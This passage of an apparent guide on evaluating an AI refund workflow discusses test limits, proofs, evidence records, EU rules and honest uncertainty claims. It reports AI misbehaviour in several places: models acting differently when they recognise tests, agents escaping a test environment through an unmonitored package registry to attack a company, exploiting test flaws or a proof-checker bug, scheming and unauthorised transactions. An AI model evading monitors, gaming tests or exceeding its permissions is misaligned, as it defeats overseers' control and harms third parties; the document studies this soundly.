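An ordinary mistake can have the same effect. If the workflow's date calculation ignores leap years, it makes no error in 2026 or 2027. But if a customer receives a lamp on February 20, 2028 and claims on March 22, the claim falls on day 31, while the workflow counts 30 days and pays.

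Sometimes nobody knows whether a program will ever cause harm. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and takes a forbidden action only if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. According to Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved, no such number exists, and there is none below 4 × 10¹⁸. The program would pass a test of any practical length, but to certify it as safe, somebody would have to prove the conjecture.

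Pérez-Acle also proves a general result for programs with no limit on time or memory. Running a program long enough will reveal any violation, but no automatic procedure can approve every safe program without also approving some unsafe ones. This result goes further than the argument about tests because it also covers procedures that read the program's code.

Stoica's database, which passed its benchmark without storing data, is a real example of a harmful shortcut. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, including Stoica, explain in *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) that the program kept only a seed, a number from which it could regenerate the benchmark's values. Adding the missing storage requirement would have narrowed only the requirement gap, and testing with unpredictable values would have narrowed only the model gap.

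Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can generally certify that either gap is closed while people's wishes and the world keep changing. People often recognise bad behaviour more easily than they can state the rule it breaks. For example, the researchers admit that they hadn't thought to require a database to store data. Some wishes emerge only in use. A manager may realise only after an agent has paid its first four-figure refund that large refunds need human approval.

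The model gap is hard to close because nobody can tell from a description of the environment alone whether it omits something important. That depends on the environment itself, which matches the fourth premise. Adding detail raises the same question about the longer description, and extra AI reviewers don't solve this if they all work from the same documents.

### How linking assumptions fail in practice

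*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists the assumptions behind tests for dangerous AI capabilities. The testers must have considered every important way the system could cause harm. They must have chosen tasks that any dangerous system would complete, and they must have drawn out the system's best performance. If developers can't justify these assumptions, Barnett and Thiergart think nobody should draw conclusions beyond the specific tests. They are mainly concerned with catastrophic risks, but the shop makes a similar assumption whenever it treats its list of frauds as complete.

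Test inputs often differ from real ones. Kaur compared two public benchmarks of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries from a large collection of chatbot conversations. Two methods of scoring similarity, one based on words and the other on a neural network's representation of the text, gave almost the same result.

| Texts compared | Word-based similarity | Neural similarity |
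|---|---|---|
| Benchmark prompts with one another | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Benchmark prompts with real queries | 0.057 | 0.055 |

The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. By other measures, the two benchmarks differed from each other about as much as they differed from the real queries, so using both doesn't give a reliable picture of real use.

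Collections of harmful prompts unsurprisingly differ from ordinary conversation. The comparison doesn't show how well the benchmarks represent real attacks, because the user queries are a sample of ordinary use. Kaur points out that a benchmark could be far from ordinary queries and close to attack traffic, as its designers intend. Checking this would require a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none. The shop has the same problem, because it can draw normal requests from its own records but has no source for attacks that thieves haven't tried yet.

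A workflow can pass every test and still fail on every real request if the test inputs differ from the real ones. This would happen if the refund workflow failed on every message in Spanish and no others, the tests were all in English, and the customers all wrote in Spanish. Kaur uses a general version of this example to show that passing every test places no upper bound on the real failure rate unless some assumption links the test inputs to the real ones.

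A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Recent system cards, the reports developers publish with new models, describe signs of this. If every invented customer lives on "Test Street", a workflow might follow the rules for all 860 of them and behave differently with real customers. Another 860 customers on the same street would add almost no information. Kaur argues more generally that if a model follows one strategy whenever it recognises a test, no combination of such tests can reveal more than that strategy allows.

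The shop can make its test records more realistic, but good behaviour in the tests isn't evidence that the model failed to recognise them as tests. A model can also mistake a real situation for a test, as when Anthropic's models attacked real companies while describing them as part of a simulation.

Results on one set of tests can also be a poor guide to results on another. Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) concerns scheming, in which an AI system secretly works against its developers or users to pursue a goal. In May 2024, Apollo built tests meant to give early warning of scheming. They measured two abilities it thought scheming would require: reasoning about oneself and keeping track of what others know. In December 2024, Apollo published tests of scheming itself. It later compared 22 models' results on both sets, running each test 100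 times per model.

The easy versions of the early-warning tests somewhat helped predict the scheming results, but the hard versions were useless or misleading. Many of the hard versions required one unusual insight. In one task, the model had to write a certain word in an email and notice, without any hint, that a filter was changing its output. Even very capable models often didn't check for this and scored zero.

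Apollo Research considers the predictive power clearly too low for high-stakes decisions. It also warns that the analysis was less rigorous than a published paper, that the set of tests was small, and that its scheming tests measured a mixture of ability and willingness. The study is only modest evidence about early-warning tests in general, but it is still a good reason for the shop to run attack campaigns instead of predicting their results from the prohibited-action trials.

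An assumption that holds on the day of release may fail later. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a program that runs correctly until a driver update leaves it with too little memory. They also note that releasing a system can change how people behave. If customers learn that the word "broken" gets them a faster refund, more of them will use it, and the shop's sample of last month's messages will no longer represent this month's.

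### Exhaustive tests and reliable test sets

Some systems have so few possible inputs that testers can try them all. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers. It has 256 × 256 = 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, and once it has passed on all of them, testers don't need to assume anything about untested pairs. The shop can do the same if the payment service's check depends only on the amount. If amounts range from $0.01 to $10,000.00, a computer can try all one million of them in minutes.

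But the shop has to know, from reading the code, that the check depends only on the amount and always gives the same answer. If the check also depended on the date, a million passed tests would cover only the day they were run. Exhaustive tests also cover only the property tested, so the adder's perfect score doesn't show that it works when it overheats.

In principle, the objection applies to every real computer. A machine with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, and Kang and Kim accept that checking every reachable state would amount to a proof. Such a check is impractical because 300 bits already allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and real machines have billions of bits.

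Pérez-Acle shows that there is no general shortcut for checking whether a program will take a forbidden action within a time limit. Someone could write a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. Any verdict that arrives before the limit is wrong, so a checker that is always right must sometimes take about as long as the limit.

Another objection is that a well-chosen sample could be as good as an exhaustive test. Goodenough and Gerhart proved in *Toward a theory of test data selection* that properly structured tests can show that a program has no errors. Their theorem requires the rule for choosing test sets to be reliable and valid, as Zhu, Hall and May (1997) explain in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*. A rule is reliable if all the test sets it permits give the same verdict. It is valid if, for every error in the program,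 at least one permitted test set would reveal it. Passing a single test set permitted by such a rule is enough, because if there were an error, some permitted set would reveal it, and the program would fail all the others too.

The theorem is correct, but testers can use it only if they know that their rule has both properties for the program being tested. That knowledge is itself a linking assumption. *Reliability of the Path Analysis Testing Strategy* (Howden, 1976) calls a set of tests reliable if it reveals an error whenever the program has one, and proves that no general procedure can produce such a set for every program.

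For every program, there is a test set that the program passes only if it has no faults, and that set can be a single test. If the program has a fault, one test that triggers it is enough, and if it has none, any test will do. But to choose the right test, the tester must already know whether the program has a fault and where.

Consistent passes don't show that a workflow is free of faults. Suppose a shop's rule for choosing tests permits only claims below $100, and the workflow handles those correctly but mishandles claims of $150. Every permitted test set passes, so the rule is perfectly reliable for this workflow, in the sense that it always gives the same result, but only because none of the permitted tests can reveal the fault.

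### Proofs and enforced limits

The argument that finite tests can't establish universal safety doesn't apply to proofs, because a proof doesn't work by listing cases. According to *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), a paper on security software written by AI agents, a machine-checked proof guarantees that code meets its specification for all inputs, while tests with known answers cover only specific inputs.

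Kang and Kim explain how a finite proof can cover unlimited runs. The usual method is to find an invariant, a property that holds at the start, that every step of the program preserves, and that rules out a violation.

The shop could prove its $200 limit in this way, assuming the limit applies to the whole order. The invariant is that refunds on each order total at most $200. For a new order, the total is zero. The payment service pays a claim only if the earlier refunds plus the new amount come to $200 or less, so no payment can break the invariant. If the model can pay only through this service, the limit holds for every message anyone could write.

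For this one property, the proof is much stronger evidence than 860 trials. Lorica likewise recommends putting hard limits outside the model, because telling the model to be careful isn't a security boundary.

The guarantee holds only for a particular specification and model of the environment. The specification doesn't restrict who receives the money, so an $80 payment to a thief satisfies it. A proof with no mistakes can also rest on a wrong model of the environment. Suppose the proof assumes that payments happen one at a time, but the shop runs two copies of the service. If an order already has $120 in refunds, both copies could read the ledger at the same time and each approve another $80, bringing the total to $280.

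Kang and Kim list four conditions that a proof of safety depends on but can't establish. The program that checks the proof must accept only valid proofs, and the mathematical theory behind it must be consistent. The formal definition of safety must match what people mean by safety, and the system described in the proof must match the one in use.

Proof checkers occasionally have faults. Version 4.34.0 of Lean, a widely used proof checker, fixed three faults that AI testing had found. An OpenAI agent had found two ways to use one of them to prove a false statement. Independent checkers can reduce this risk.

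A formal proof may also establish something slightly different from what its readers expect. Lorica describes a comparison of OpenAI's written proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which model fluid motion, with its Lean version. At one point, the Lean version needed a stronger assumption and so proved a weaker result. The researchers concluded only that the Lean code hadn't verified the written proof as it stood, not that the written proof was wrong.

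Enforced permissions depend on a similar condition, because a monitor can block only actions that pass through it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left a test environment through its package registry, a service for downloading software, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kang and Kim describe the registry as a path that the monitor didn't cover. In the refund workflow, the $200 block would fail the same way if another tool could issue gift cards. The shop can list its tools and check each one, which is much easier than predicting how a model will respond to every message.

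### Belief in a fault-free program

Perhaps the shop needs only good reason to believe that the workflow has no dangerous faults, not certainty. *Assessing the risk due to software faults* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1998) defends a version of this view. A program without faults never fails, so the probability that a program will run any number of times without failing is at least the probability that it has no faults.

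This can support long-term claims that a low failure rate can't. Over five years, the shop would receive about 60,000 requests that press for a prohibited action. Demonstrating a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean trials, yet a workflow with that rate would have only about a 0.25% chance (0.9999^60,000) of handling all those requests without a breach. If the shop could instead justify 90% confidence that a breach is impossible, that chance would be at least 90%.

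Bertolino and Strigini consider such confidence plausible in a few situations, such as when the program is extremely simple and thoroughly checked, or when the claim concerns one kind of failure that a formal proof rules out. The code that blocks changes to payee accounts might qualify, but the language model that writes the replies would not. Assessors also need evidence that companies seldom collect, such as how often similar programs turned out to have faults after the same checks.

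Tests can add to this confidence, but 300 clean trials add far less if a faulty workflow would fail once in a million requests than if it would fail once in 100. The linking assumption is what the shop believes about how a faulty workflow would behave, and that belief doesn't come from the 300 results.

Bertolino and Strigini emphasise that the conclusion is still a probability. Even with 90% confidence, there is a one-in-ten chance that the workflow has a fault, and the 90% doesn't show how often a faulty workflow would fail. They therefore recommend realistic tests. A single realistic test can expose a fault like the one in the Ariane 5 rocket's guidance system, which was certain to destroy the mission.

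### The limits of all empirical knowledge

Critics can object that if the shop can't call its workflow safe because some cases remain untested, then by the same standard nobody can call anything safe. Nobody has tested every loaf of bread or every steel beam, but people eat bread and stand on bridges, and it would be silly to say that they know nothing about either.

The logic isn't specific to AI, but the assumptions that link tested cases to untested ones are harder to support for AI. Engineers who test a beam with a load of ten tonnes can infer from a well-established theory of steel that a sound beam will also hold five. No comparable theory predicts how a language model will treat one message from how it treated a similar one, and a small change of wording sometimes reverses the result. Thieves also look for the cases that the testers missed, whereas the load on a bridge isn't deliberately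 aimed at its weakest beam.

Engineers approve a bridge for a stated load, not for every possible flood, collision and earthquake. Similarly, even if we fully trust ordinary induction, a good random sample supports an estimate for similar requests next month, not a claim about every input in every circumstance.

### What doesn't follow from the argument

Finite tests are still useful. A failed test can prove that a workflow is capable of harm, and passed tests can rule out high failure rates if the shop has good reasons for its linking assumptions. Barnett and Thiergart doubt many of these assumptions but still think developers should probably run the evaluations, because the results are informative about what a model can do.

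The hardest examples may also be rare in practice. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and found that a short test usually gave the right answer. Programs that defeat every test tend to be designed to do so. This is much more reassuring about accidental faults than about an attacker looking for a weakness, though real workflows aren't random programs.

The argument also doesn't show that the workflow is unsafe. That would require a harmful case or other evidence that one exists. A system can be safe even if a particular method could never confirm it. Pérez-Acle gives the example of a program that takes a forbidden action only if a given set of rules certifies the program as safe. If the rules certified it, it would take the action and be unsafe. Rules that never certify an unsafe program therefore can't certify this one, so it never takes the action and is safe.

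The shop employs clerks even though, as with the workflow, no number of correctly handled refunds can prove that a clerk will never pay a thief.

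## What evidence to keep

The evidence record is the set of files that lets a customer, an auditor or next year's manager check the shop's test results without having been there. It should show them what the shop tested and what it left out, and let them recompute the verdict.

Readers can't check the verdict from a summary report, such as a two-page memo stating that the workflow passed 282 of 300 normal trials. They can't check it from operating logs either, which record what the workflow does with real customers after release, because those logs contain no pass conditions or grades.

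Published AI results often lack this kind of backing. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a reporting system that covers 101,843 results from 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The paper reports systematic gaps in reporting and warns that readers can't reliably see what a report omits or trace an overall claim to its evidence. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) identifies problems with reproducibility, accessibility and accountability, and proposes a concise summary format. The shop needs both a short summary for most readers and the full record for anyone who doubts the summary.

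### The contents of the record

| Item | What a stranger can check with it |
|---|---|
| The dated plan | Whether the shop applied the thresholds and exclusions it had fixed beforehand |
| Exact versions of the model, instructions, tools, permissions, policy and test data | Whether the workflow in use is the one the shop tested |
| Every trial, including crashed and excluded ones | Whether any failures are missing from the count |
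| Full traces, and the state of the systems before and after each trial | What the workflow did, whatever its reply claimed |
| Grader outputs, and people's checks of a sample | Whether the grader applied the pass conditions correctly |
| Deviations, with dates and reasons | Which changes the testers made after seeing results |
| The release decision, with reasons and a signature | Who accepted the remaining risk, and why |

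Crashed trials are the easiest evidence to throw away. Suppose the shop reports 18 failures in 300 normal trials, but the record contains 312 starts. The testers excluded 12 starts because they believed the test environment was down, and reran those requests. But the environment's log shows that it was up during four of the 12, so the workflow itself must have crashed. If those four requests passed on the rerun, the correct count is 22 failures, which is one over the limit and changes the verdict from a pass to inconclusive. Nobody could find this mistake if the shop had kept only the 300 counted trials.

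Mistakes can also surface after publication. Anthropic (2025) put a dated list of changes at the front of its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The September 2 entry corrects the results of a test called Claude Code Impossible Tasks. Anthropic had already published the correct numbers in a later document on August 5, so the two documents gave different results for four weeks. The shop should keep the old version of any report it corrects, so that readers can see what changed.

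### One trial in full

The table shows the record of one temptation trial, in which the customer's bank account has closed and an old email mentions another account.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trial | P-147; prohibited-action column, "Pay the refund" cell; first run |
| Plan | Version 1, lodged September 14, 2026 |
| Time | October 6, 2026, 10:14:07 to 10:14:52 UTC |
| System | The model identifier that the provider returned with each call; instructions, version 31; tools and permissions, version 14; refund policy of August 1 |
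| Starting state | An $80 lamp, delivered 12 days ago; refund approved; bank account closed; a second account named in an email from 2024 |
| Input | The customer's message, in full |
| Trace | Looks up the order; tries to pay and gets "account closed"; searches old emails; tries to change the payee account and is blocked; sends the claim to staff; replies |
| Final state | No payment in the ledger; payee account unchanged; claim in the staff queue |
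| Grader | Ledger script, version 9: pass, with one blocked attempt noted. Reply grader: pass |
| Human check | A clerk read the trace on October 8 and agreed |
| Exclusions and deviations | None |
| Counted as | Pass |

A spreadsheet of results would contain only the last line of the trace. The full trace also includes the blocked attempt, so an engineer who later wants to remove the block can first search the record for such attempts.

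The model identifier comes from the provider's replies because the shop's own settings show only which model it asked for.

### Proving that the plan came first

The shop can type any date it likes at the top of a plan. To prove that the plan is older than the results, it can use a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file. The procedure has four steps:

1. The shop saves the plan and the written cases in one file and adds a long random string.
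2. It runs the file through SHA-256, a public hash function that turns any file into 64 characters.
3. It sends only those characters to an outside time-stamping service, which signs them together with the date, or posts them in a public registry.
4. After the tests, it gives the file to whoever wants to check. They calculate the hash again and compare it with the lodged one.

Changing the limit from 21 failures to 22 would produce a completely different hash. To cheat, the shop would need two plans with the same hash, and finding such a pair by brute force would take around 10¹⁹ years at a trillion attempts a second. The hash also keeps the test cases secret in the meantime. Without the random string, someone who knew everything in the file except one number could try each possible number until the hash matched.

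The plan can include the sampling program and its random seed in place of the 300 normal requests, which customers haven't written yet. Anyone with the requests from those two weeks can then repeat the draw.

This proves only that the file existed by a certain date. The shop could still have run the test in secret first. It could also have lodged three plans, with limits of 16, 19 and 21 failures, and later produced the one whose limit the workflow met. A registry that publicly lists every plan under the shop's name would reveal the extra plans. The model provider's bills are a partial check for secret runs. If they show five times as many calls as the record does, the shop may have left runs out of the record, but runs made through a separate account would not appear on those bills.

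The results need their own hashes, because a hash of the plan doesn't protect them. The shop can hash each trial's file when the trial ends and lodge the list of hashes every evening. After that, nobody can change a failure to a pass without the change being detectable. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) includes tamper-evident logs of a system's actions among the checks for an assessor. But a hash can't show whether a file was accurate when the shop created it.

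### What someone can reproduce later

Anyone with the stored grades can recompute the verdict, and should get exactly the same answer. With the traces and final states, they can also regrade the trials, perhaps with a better grader, even after the original model is no longer available. This is the main reason to keep full traces. If the grader was a hosted model that the provider has withdrawn, people can still read the traces.

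Rerunning the trials is different because the outputs vary. If the workflow's true pass rate is 95%, two runs of 300 independent trials will differ by more than ten failures about one time in 20. A second run with 24 failures would change the verdict, but it wouldn't show that the shop invented its original 18, because the same workflow could easily produce both results.

Once the provider withdraws the model, nobody can run the trials again. The shop could save a copy of an openly available model, but not of one it reaches only through a provider's service. If the provider announces the withdrawal date in advance, the shop can run the old and new versions on the same cases before then. After that, the stored traces are the only evidence of how the old version behaved, because tests of the new version don't show that. The traces could matter if a customer disputes a refund from when the old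 version was in use.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that even a highly detailed report may not let outsiders replicate every result, because the model version, the surrounding software or the test itself may be private.

### A count that nobody can recover

One missing number can limit what can be calculated from a test report. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 gives the number of flagged prompts (4 of 328) but not the number of harmful responses. Kaur can therefore calculate a 95% confidence interval for the rate per prompt (0.33% to 3.09%), but not for the rate per response.

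The card reports that, for one flagged prompt, the model was "disrupted" in about half of its responses. If that means two or three harmful responses out of five, and the other three flagged prompts had between one and five each, the total could be anywhere from 5 to 18, or 0.3% to 1.1% of all responses. Reporting three or four more numbers would have removed this uncertainty. A better statistical method wouldn't narrow the range, because the uncertainty is about what Anthropic observed.

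The distinction is also easy to lose when others repeat a result. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s Claude 2 Is a Faster, Kinder, More Constricted Version* restated the finding as a harmful response in four of more than 300 cases, which a reader could easily mistake for a rate per response.

Kaur's preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers suggests that incomplete reporting is common. Only one result included both an exact count of harmful outcomes and an exact number of trials. None included enough information to judge how far related trials depended on one another. Kaur's proposed template includes fields for all of these, as well as the unit that counts as a trial and the number of responses per prompt. Most of this requires no new measurements, because a laboratory already has the data when it runs the test.

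The shop could make the same mistake with its attack campaigns. "No successes in 40 campaigns" is the right headline, but the record also needs the number of attempts in each campaign. Forty campaigns that each stopped after three messages would be much weaker evidence than 40 that used all 100.

### Legal duties in the EU

The European Union's AI Act will require much of this record for high-risk systems once the postponed rules apply. The European Commission's *Article 11*, which includes the July 2026 amendments, requires technical documentation to exist before the system goes on the market or into service, and the provider must keep it up to date. Smaller companies may give the required information in a simplified form.

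The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum a provider must document, including the system's version and how it relates to earlier ones, the testing procedures and data, why the performance measures are appropriate, and relevant changes over the system's life. The provider must also include test logs and all test reports, "dated and signed by the responsible persons".

Under *Article 18*, the provider must keep the documentation available to national authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. The article doesn't give customers or researchers any right to see the documentation.

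The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, partly so that providers can monitor them in use. Providers must keep the operating logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. They must keep test documentation for ten years, so a company that files its test traces with its operating logs could delete the traces much too early. The European Commission's *Recital 71* says the documentation must contain what is needed to assess whether the system complies.

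Annex IV requires only a dated signature, which is weaker evidence than a hash deposited with an outside party. It also doesn't define a test log, so a provider might argue that crashed or excluded trials don't belong in one. The refund workflow probably falls outside these rules, but the shop can still use Annex IV as a checklist.

### A standard for the summary report

McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM, a standard for reporting benchmarks that measure whether a model could help someone misuse chemical or biological agents. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria, and a report earns one point, half a point or no points on each.

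The developer has to give, among other things, the exact model versions, the number of runs and an example test item. The developer also has to state whether anyone compared an automated grader with human graders, and whether the score thresholds were chosen before or after the run. All of this must be in the report itself. For example, the report gets no credit for human comparison scores that appear only in the benchmark's original paper.

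For its o3 model, OpenAI changed ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory protocols, from multiple-choice to open-ended to make it harder and more realistic. The change may well have improved the test, but a reader who didn't know about it would compare the score with results from an easier version.

STREAM assesses only the reporting, so a badly designed test can get full marks if the report contains enough for outsiders to see its flaws. A full score also doesn't mean that readers can recompute the verdict, so it can't replace the evidence record. Two of its criteria would still improve the shop's record of its decision: how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether there were notable disagreements about what they meant.

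### Privacy, storage and secrecy

The 300 normal requests come from real customers and may contain addresses, bank details or descriptions of injuries. The amended AI Act confirms that EU data protection law applies to personal data processed under the Act. A duty to keep documentation for ten years therefore does not give general permission to keep every customer's message that long.

The usual remedy is pseudonymisation. Before the trials, the shop replaces names, addresses and account numbers with invented ones and stores the key separately. It lets only a few people see the key, logs each time they use it, and deletes it on a fixed date. The amended Act requires similar safeguards when companies use especially sensitive data, such as health data, to detect bias.

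Pseudonymisation doesn't fully protect customers, because someone who writes that the lamp caught fire at her sister's wedding may be identifiable without her name. The replacement details also have to look realistic.

If the shop has to delete a customer's message, it can no longer verify any hash that covered it. This is a reason to hash every trial separately, so that the shop can delete one file, note the date and reason, and still prove that the other 299 are unchanged.

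Storage is usually a smaller problem. If each of the plan's 820 single trials and up to 4,000 campaign attempts produces 2 megabytes of text and logs, the total is about 10 gigabytes. At two cents per gigabyte a month, that costs less than $30 over ten years. But if the shop saved a full copy of a 5-gigabyte database before and after every run, it would need about 48 terabytes, at almost $1,000 a month. Saving the starting database once and then only the changes would avoid this.

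If the shop publishes the whole record, a thief could reuse a successful attack, and developers could fit the next version of the workflow to the published cases. The shop can instead publish the counts, the graders' instructions and a few redacted examples, and let an auditor inspect the rest. STREAM similarly lets a developer leave out dangerous details without losing credit if the report confirms that an independent body received them and includes a statement from that body. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several developers already share many details of their tests with outside organisations such as national AI safety institutes.

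Readers then have to trust the auditor, so the auditor should state exactly what was checked, for example "We recomputed the verdict from all 860 trials and read 50 traces chosen at random" rather than "We reviewed the evaluation." Readers can then judge what the auditor could have caught. For public benchmarks, Kaur goes further and recommends that independent bodies hold the test sets under controlled access, because developers' scores on public tests eventually stop being informative. The shop could instead publish its old cases once it has replaced them, after removing any attack that still works.

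## How to state what the tests leave uncertain

An auditor who recomputes the verdict confirms only that the workflow passed. Somebody still has to tell managers and customers what the pass means, including what it leaves uncertain.

Residual uncertainty is what could still be wrong after the tests have passed. Part of it is sampling error, which the shop can quantify. The workflow took no prohibited action in 300 trials, but the true rate of such actions could be as high as 0.99%. Another part is doubt about the linking assumptions, such as that real thieves will write messages like the ones in the tests. The shop can argue for that assumption but can seldom measure how far it holds. The rest is harm that nobody thought to test for, such as forwarding a customer's description of an injury to the lamp's manufacturer.

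The phrase "95% confidence" covers only the sampling error, so a good statement puts the other doubts next to the number.

### Residual uncertainty and residual risk

Residual risk is the harm the shop still expects once its safeguards are in place. NIST defines it as the risk that remains after risk treatment (cited in Samadi, 2026, *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*).

The workflow failed 18 of its 300 normal trials, or 6%. At that rate it would make about 3,000 mistakes a month. Residual risk is the harm those mistakes do after staff have corrected what they can. But the true failure rate could be as high as 8.8%, which would mean 4,400 mistakes a month. Residual uncertainty is not knowing which rate is closer to the truth.

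The remedies also differ. Running more trials would narrow the range between 3,000 and 4,400 but would not prevent any mistakes. To limit the losses from those mistakes, the shop could set a daily spending cap, although this would not improve its estimate of the failure rate.

### The parts of a sound claim

A sound claim includes the version tested, the use covered, the test conditions, the result, a bound with its confidence level, the assumptions, the untested areas and an expiry date.

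The version tested includes the safeguards around the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often models made unauthorised transactions in deliberately difficult workplace tasks. Without a policy telling the model when to ask for approval, the rate was 38.0% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and 6.8% for GPT-6 Astra. With the policy, the rates were 7.4% and 4.3%. Sol's rate was more than five times Astra's without the policy but less than twice Astra's with it, so the claim that Astra makes far fewer unauthorised transactions is hard to interpret unless it specifies the setup.

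A claim can cover more than one version if it sets a limit on which ones. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed an argument by Anthropic that covers Claude Opus 4.6 "or a less capable Anthropic model". In an earlier argument, which METR (2025) also reviewed, Anthropic put the risk of sabotage by two older Claude models at "very low but not negligible" and specified which future models the assessment would cover.

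The conditions include how hard the testers tried. In its guidance on outside evaluations, OpenAI describes a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in which a tenfold increase in the budget for generated text improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the largest budget, so the score showed what the model could do with that budget, not the most it could do. The shop's attackers had up to 100 attempts per campaign, so the shop's claim has to include that number.

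A result can also depend on what the testers chose to count as a success. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After METR disqualified successes in which the model had exploited flaws in the tests, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

Here are two statements about the same refund tests. The first overclaims:

> Our refund assistant is proven safe. In more than 4,800 tests, it never changed the account a refund goes to or revealed another customer's data.

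The second is sound:

> In October 2026, we tested our refund workflow (the model version named in the record, instructions version 31, tools version 14, refund policy of August 1) on claims from individual customers. It handled 282 of 300 randomly drawn September requests correctly, so we estimate that it fails on at most 8.8% of such requests. It took no prohibited action in 300 trials that tempted it or asked it to take one, but the true rate in such trials could be as high as 0.99%. None of 40 attack campaigns of up to 100 attempts each succeeded, but the true success rate could be as high as 7.2%. All three bounds have 95% confidence. They assume that the trials were independent, that real requests and attacks resemble the tested ones, and that our graders missed almost no failures. We did not test photographs, business customers or holiday gift returns. This statement expires on December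 31, 2026, or earlier if we change the workflow or who uses it.

| Part | "Proven safe" statement | Sound statement |
|---|---|---|
| Version | None, so it seems to cover every later update | Names the model, instructions, tools and policy |
| Use | Any refund for anyone | Claims from individual customers |
| Conditions | None | Describes the requests, temptations and attackers' budget |
| Result | Counts 4,000 linked attack attempts as tests and omits 18 failures | Counts 40 campaigns and reports the failures |
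| Bound | Implies that the rate is zero | Gives a bound for each kind of trial |
| Assumptions | None | Names three that a reader can dispute |
| Untested areas | None | Names three |
| Expiry | Never | A date, or the next change |

The test count in the first statement may be accurate. If every campaign used all 100 attempts, the shop ran 4,820 tests, counted that way. The statement is misleading because of the word "proven" and what it leaves out.

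Each of the three bounds in the second statement could be wrong, so the confidence that all three hold together is only guaranteed to be at least 85%.

### Kaur's ladder of claims

The strength of the claim that a clean result supports depends on the number of trials and on the harm rate that would make a system bad. Kaur ranks the possible claims by strength, again assuming that a good system causes harm half as often as a bad one. The table shows how many independent harm-free trials each claim needs.

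| Claim | Bad rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The harm rate is below some stated bound | Any number | Any number | Any number | Any number |
| The odds that the system is bad have halved | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A system this bad would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds have fallen tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
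| The odds have fallen a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

With 300 clean trials, the shop has just enough evidence for the third claim if it considers a 1% breach rate bad. If it considers 0.1% bad, it can state only its bound. A developer with 520 clean prompts could claim a tenfold drop at a bad rate of 1%, which Kaur considers stronger than any claim in current system cards. At a bad rate of 0.01%, the same developer could say only that the harm rate is probably below 1 in 174. Kaur wants developers to publish that sentence instead of reporting that they observed no harmful outputs.

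Kaur also proposes a reporting template with 22 fields, which a developer fills in separately for each kind of harm. The table shows some of these fields for changes to the payee account, assuming the shop wrote its 150 payment trials as 25 versions of each of six stories.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Kind of harm | The workflow changes the payee account |
| Procedure | Written cases: plain requests and temptations |
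| Unit that counts as a trial | One run of one case |
| Trials and failures | 150 and 0 |
| Correlation within a story | 0.1 (assumed), which leaves about 44 effective trials |
| Upper bound | 2.0% if the trials are independent; 4.0% allowing for the shared stories |
| Likeness to real attacks | Unknown, because the shop has no collection of real attacks |
| Claim the result supports | The upper bound only |

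Without the correlation field, the shop would have claimed too much. Halving the odds at a 1% bad rate takes 138 trials. The shop ran 150, which seems like enough, but after accounting for correlation they amount to only 44 effective trials.

In the template's last field, Kaur wants the developer to state whether the harm is probably too rare for any affordable test to rule out and, if so, to name the other evidence the developer relies on.

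### Safety cases

A safety case combines test results with that other evidence in one argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965 and that the car industry, healthcare and other fields later adopted it. A safety case contains a claim about a system in a particular setting, an argument for the claim and evidence for each step. A good one also records defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong.

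| Part | A small case for the refund workflow |
|---|---|
| Claim | Until December 31, the workflow will change the payee account in fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests that press for it |
| Argument | The model can act only through its tools, and no tool can write to the payee accounts table |
| Evidence | An engineer's review of every tool; 150 clean trials; 40 failed attack campaigns |
| Defeaters | The tool that edits customer profiles might also reach the table; somebody might add a tool later |

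The 150 trials cannot support this claim alone, because their bound is 2.0% at best. Most of the support comes from the engineer's review, and the trials test whether that review missed an obvious route. The argument would have been refuted if a single account had changed. None did, which makes the argument somewhat more credible, but an engineer still has to read the code to answer the question about the profile tool.

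In its published safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind claims that the model can't cause severe harm through scheming. It argues that to do so, the model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled person and awareness of its own situation, and that tests show it lacks at least one. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six outsiders examined the safety case, each working about one day a week for three months.

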